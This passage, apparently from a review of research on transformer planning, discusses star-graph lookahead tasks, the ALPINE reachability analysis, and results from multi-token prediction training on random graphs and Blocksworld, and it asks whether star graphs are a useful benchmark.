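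A star stored in the model's weights therefore has the same shape and chance level as one in the prompt, but the number of edges no longer determines how many steps the model must take to answer, because training has already linked each leaf to its first node. The model has learned more than a list of edges, since it never saw the test routes in training, but it may not search when it answers. If someone changes an edge, a model that searches the prompt can adjust immediately, while a model with a stored geometry might need its vectors rearranged. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that such interdependent storage makes single facts harder to edit.

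The success was also less complete on trees that fork at every node below the root. Accuracy was above chance, but the task was much harder when the test routes shared no branch with the training routes.

### Routes that the model must join

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, describe another way to head for a distant target without a search. They trained transformers on routes through a fixed directed graph of 100 to 500 nodes, then asked for routes between new pairs of nodes. An ideal method needs two tables:

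- The adjacency table A(i, k) is 1 if an edge leads from node i to node k.
- The reachability table R(t, k) is 1 if some route leads from node k to target t.

At node i, the method picks any k for which A(i, k) and R(t, k) are both 1, and repeats this until it arrives. It never looks more than one step ahead, because R already contains the distant information. (The correct pairs in Frydenlund's scratchpad are a small reachability table for the star, which is why the models could choose so easily once they had them.)

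Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can hold both tables. In their simplified model, training produces weights that play the same two roles, and each candidate gets the score

score(k) = A(i, k) + R(t, k).

Ordinary one-layer transformers behaved similarly. On graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, almost all of their attention went to the target, and their weights closely matched the adjacency table and part of the reachability table.

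Only part of it, because R(t, k) grows only if a training route to t passes through k after its starting node. If there are training routes to t but none of them passes through k, training keeps lowering R(t, k), even if k does lead to t. Consider this small graph:

```
    1 --> 2 --> 3 --> 4
    1 --> 6
    8 --> 5 --> 3
```

Suppose the training routes are 1 2, 1 6, 2 3 and 8 5 3 4, and the task is to find a route from 1 to 4. Every edge of the answer, 1 2 3 4, appears in the training routes. But at node 1 the model must choose between 2 and 6, and no training route to 4 passes through either, so R is low for both and the model has to guess.

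Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* how predicting two nodes at a time can supply the missing entry. An extra transfer layer turns the model's prediction of the next node into a prediction of the node after it, and learns the graph's edges in doing so. On the training route 8 5 3 4, the second prediction at node 8 should be 3. The transfer layer has learned that 2 leads to 3, so training raises the score of 2 to make 3 more likely. This increases R(4, 2), the missing entry, but also slightly strengthens an edge from 8 to 2 that doesn't exist. The benefit of the new entries outweighed the harm from this side effect.

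They tested this on random graphs of 100 nodes. The table shows accuracy in per cent, grouped by the number of steps the model takes from the start before it first reaches a node that the training routes link to the target. The graph above is a two-step case because the first such node, 3, is two steps from the start.

| Training | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
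| Two tokens, standard version | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Two tokens, improved version | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |

The improved version uses a six-layer transformer as its transfer layer and gives that layer the true next node during training. It helps most on routes that the model must join from several pieces, but these routes remain much harder than the others. The vectors also have to be large enough. With 300 nodes and vectors of 120 numbers, the standard two-token version scored 50% on two-step cases, below the 56% for next-token training.

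Wang and colleagues call the inability to join routes a fundamental limitation of current transformers. The results on the stored stars are evidence against this, because every test route there had to be joined from single edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the ALPINE models failed because they trained only on routes and did not memorise edges separately. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues included every edge as a separate route in their training data, and next-token training still reached only 64% on two-step cases.

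The direction of the edges may matter more. The ALPINE graphs run one way, and on the large stars, models trained only on edges pointing away from the root also failed. Random graphs also have no separate arms for the vectors to cluster by. The proof in *ALPINE* gives every node an unrelated vector, which rules out a geometry. But the trained transformers had the same trouble, even though training could adjust their vectors. Adding reversed edges to the ALPINE training data would be a simple test of whether direction is the cause.

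### Can a star stand in for other tasks?

Several researchers have used the star to argue for new architectures and training objectives. Frydenlund considers it unsuitable for this, because ordinary decoder-only models can learn it after small changes to the training data. A new architecture that solves the star may therefore fix a problem with the data that a researcher could have fixed more easily.

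The gains on other tasks are real but uneven. Multi-token prediction, for example, helped Jianhao Huang and colleagues' models much more on logic puzzles than on number puzzles. Zhong and colleagues tried two-token training on Blocksworld, a classic planning test about rearranging stacks of blocks, in which each arrangement is a node and each legal move is an edge. With the largest training set, next-token training scored 77.9%, the standard two-token version 76.3% and the improved version 85.7%. The standard version therefore did not beat next-token training, although a similar change is enough to solve a star. The comparison isn't exact, because the Blocksworld models learned one fixed graph while the star changes with every prompt. Still, the result supports Frydenlund's warning that a large gain on stars is a poor predictor of the gain on other tasks.

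Stars also have meaningless labels, unlike most practical problems. Someone who reads the steps of a pasta recipe in random order can tell that boiling the water comes before draining the pasta. A model can't tell from the labels whether node 8 comes before node 2. Frydenlund expects meaningful labels would make it much easier to reconstruct a path, and doubts that the shortcut matters as much in ordinary language. The experiments did little to test either view.

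The star task's defenders value it as the cleanest case of lookahead, while Frydenlund sees it as unusually fragile because many minor changes make it learnable. Both are right. Equal arms, a single fork and a target that is always a leaf make a correct answer easy to interpret, but they also remove the easier training examples from which a model could learn. A failure after training only on stars of one size is therefore weak evidence about models trained on more varied data.

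Star graphs work better as a test for models that learned to search on other graphs. Saparov and colleagues used them this way, and their model trained on graphs with a balanced mix of depths did better on star graphs than the one trained on ordinary random graphs. Researchers could compare architectures by training each on graphs of mixed depth and holding out star graphs for the test.
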